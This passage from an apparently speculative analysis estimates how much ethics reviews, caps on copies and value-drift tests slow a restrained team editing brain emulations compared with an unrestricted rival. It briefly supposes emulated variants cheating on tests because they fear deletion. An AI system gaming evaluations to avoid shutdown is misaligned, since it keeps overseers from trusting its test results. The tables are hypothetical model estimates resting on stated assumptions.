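| Grade 2 with a cap of 100 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| Grade 3 with 20 variants a round | Stalls | 2.5 | 15 |

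The grade 1 figures are for a programme that finds a volunteer whose edited copies mostly still accept deletion, and that stores the copies who change their minds. Without such a volunteer, the programme would have to store nearly all the failed copies, but storage is so cheap that the gap would hardly change. Under grade 2, most of the gap comes from the cap. If edits are harmful, raising the cap from 100 to 1,000 lowers the gap from 4.3 to 1.8, but damages many more people.

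Under grade 3, work stalls when runs take a lot of computing power, because failed variants gradually fill the hardware. If the team had room for 20 copies and kept every failed variant running at human speed, it would have no space for even one new variant after 14 rounds. It could continue only with more or better machines. When runs take little computing power, the grade 3 figures could still be too low, since the team would probably need a full ethics committee review each time. If each review took six weeks, as was typical at Mount Sinai, the gaps of 2.5 and 15 would become 3.3 and 19.

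The last figure is also somewhat artificial, because a team that obeyed grade 3 would never run a search in which 98 per cent of edits do harm. It would stick to mild edits and make faster progress per variant than the table implies, but it might have to stop once it ran out of edits with enough evidence behind them.

### What careful methods change

Both teams can use most of the methods for getting more from each variant. The next table starts from grade 2 with a cap of 100 and makes one change at a time.

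| Change | Neutral edits | Harmful edits |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| Reviews take place during the tests | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Both teams predict which edits will work | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Only the unrestricted team predicts | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Both teams screen edits on a million circuit models | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Both teams can use gradients on whole brains | About 1.2 | About 1.2 |
| Only the restrained team tests for value drift | 2.6 | 6.1 |

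Circuit models help most among the methods that might exist early on. The figures are based on an assumed correlation of 0.5 between effects in circuit models and effects on the whole brain, which nobody can check yet. If the team could also hold its reviews during the tests, the gaps would fall to about 1.1 and 1.3. Gradients would help even more, but nobody can yet use them on a whole brain.

Testing for value drift widens the gap because it adds about five weeks to each round. If both teams tested for drift, the gaps would be 1.7 and 4.0, slightly below the starting figures, because the two-week review would be a smaller share of a longer round.

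Methods that shorten rounds can make reviews a bottleneck. Switching edits on and off in consenting subjects might produce a batch of results in a day and a half. If the board took two weeks to review each batch, the work would take about ten times as long as the tests alone. If the board instead approved a range of doses and a list of permitted receptors at the start, review would add two weeks only once.

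### The input that matters most

If runs use few resources and the team has a cap, the gap depends mainly on how rare good edits are. With a cap of 100, the gap rises from 1.8 to about 28 if the average edit goes from neutral to three standard deviations harmful. When edits are neutral, adding six-week reviews raises the gap only from 1.5 to 2.5.

The size of the rare successes matters as well as their number. In the earlier example where improvements twice as large are a quarter as common, the best of 10,000 variants is about ten times as good as the best of 100, which would make the gap about 12 even if the average edit did no harm. But the teams may be able to choose how big a change to make. If each team uses the edit size that suits it best, the restrained team needs 2.4 times as many rounds and the gap is 2.9. That seems a more reasonable guess than 28 for edits that engineers can weaken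 smoothly, such as a change in how strongly a receptor responds. Choosing the size doesn't help with edits that are all or nothing.

The gaps measured in other sciences fit the neutral case better than the harmful one, but no science has had a comparable cap.

### What the model leaves out

The estimate's biggest simplification is probably its assumption that each team keeps only its best variant. If useful edits work independently, a team could combine all the ones it found in a round, and a cap of 100 against 10,000 could produce a nearly hundredfold gap.

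Every round in the model also takes the same amount of time, but better minds on faster hardware might finish each round sooner than the last. If every round took 5 per cent less time than the one before, fifty rounds would take 185 weeks instead of 500, but fifty reviews would still take 100 weeks. The reviews would then multiply the total time by 1.5 rather than 1.2.

The model also leaves out variants who cheat on tests because they fear deletion. If cheating reduced the accuracy of the unrestricted team's tests from 0.8 to 0.7, the gap with neutral edits would shrink from 1.8 to 1.6.

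Finally, in this estimate both teams start on the same day with the same emulation, but in reality one would probably have a working emulation first. With costly runs, the careful team would need a two-year head start to finish its equivalent of 50 rounds at the same time as its rival. With cheap runs, it would need about eight years if the edits are neutral and 31 years if they are harmful.
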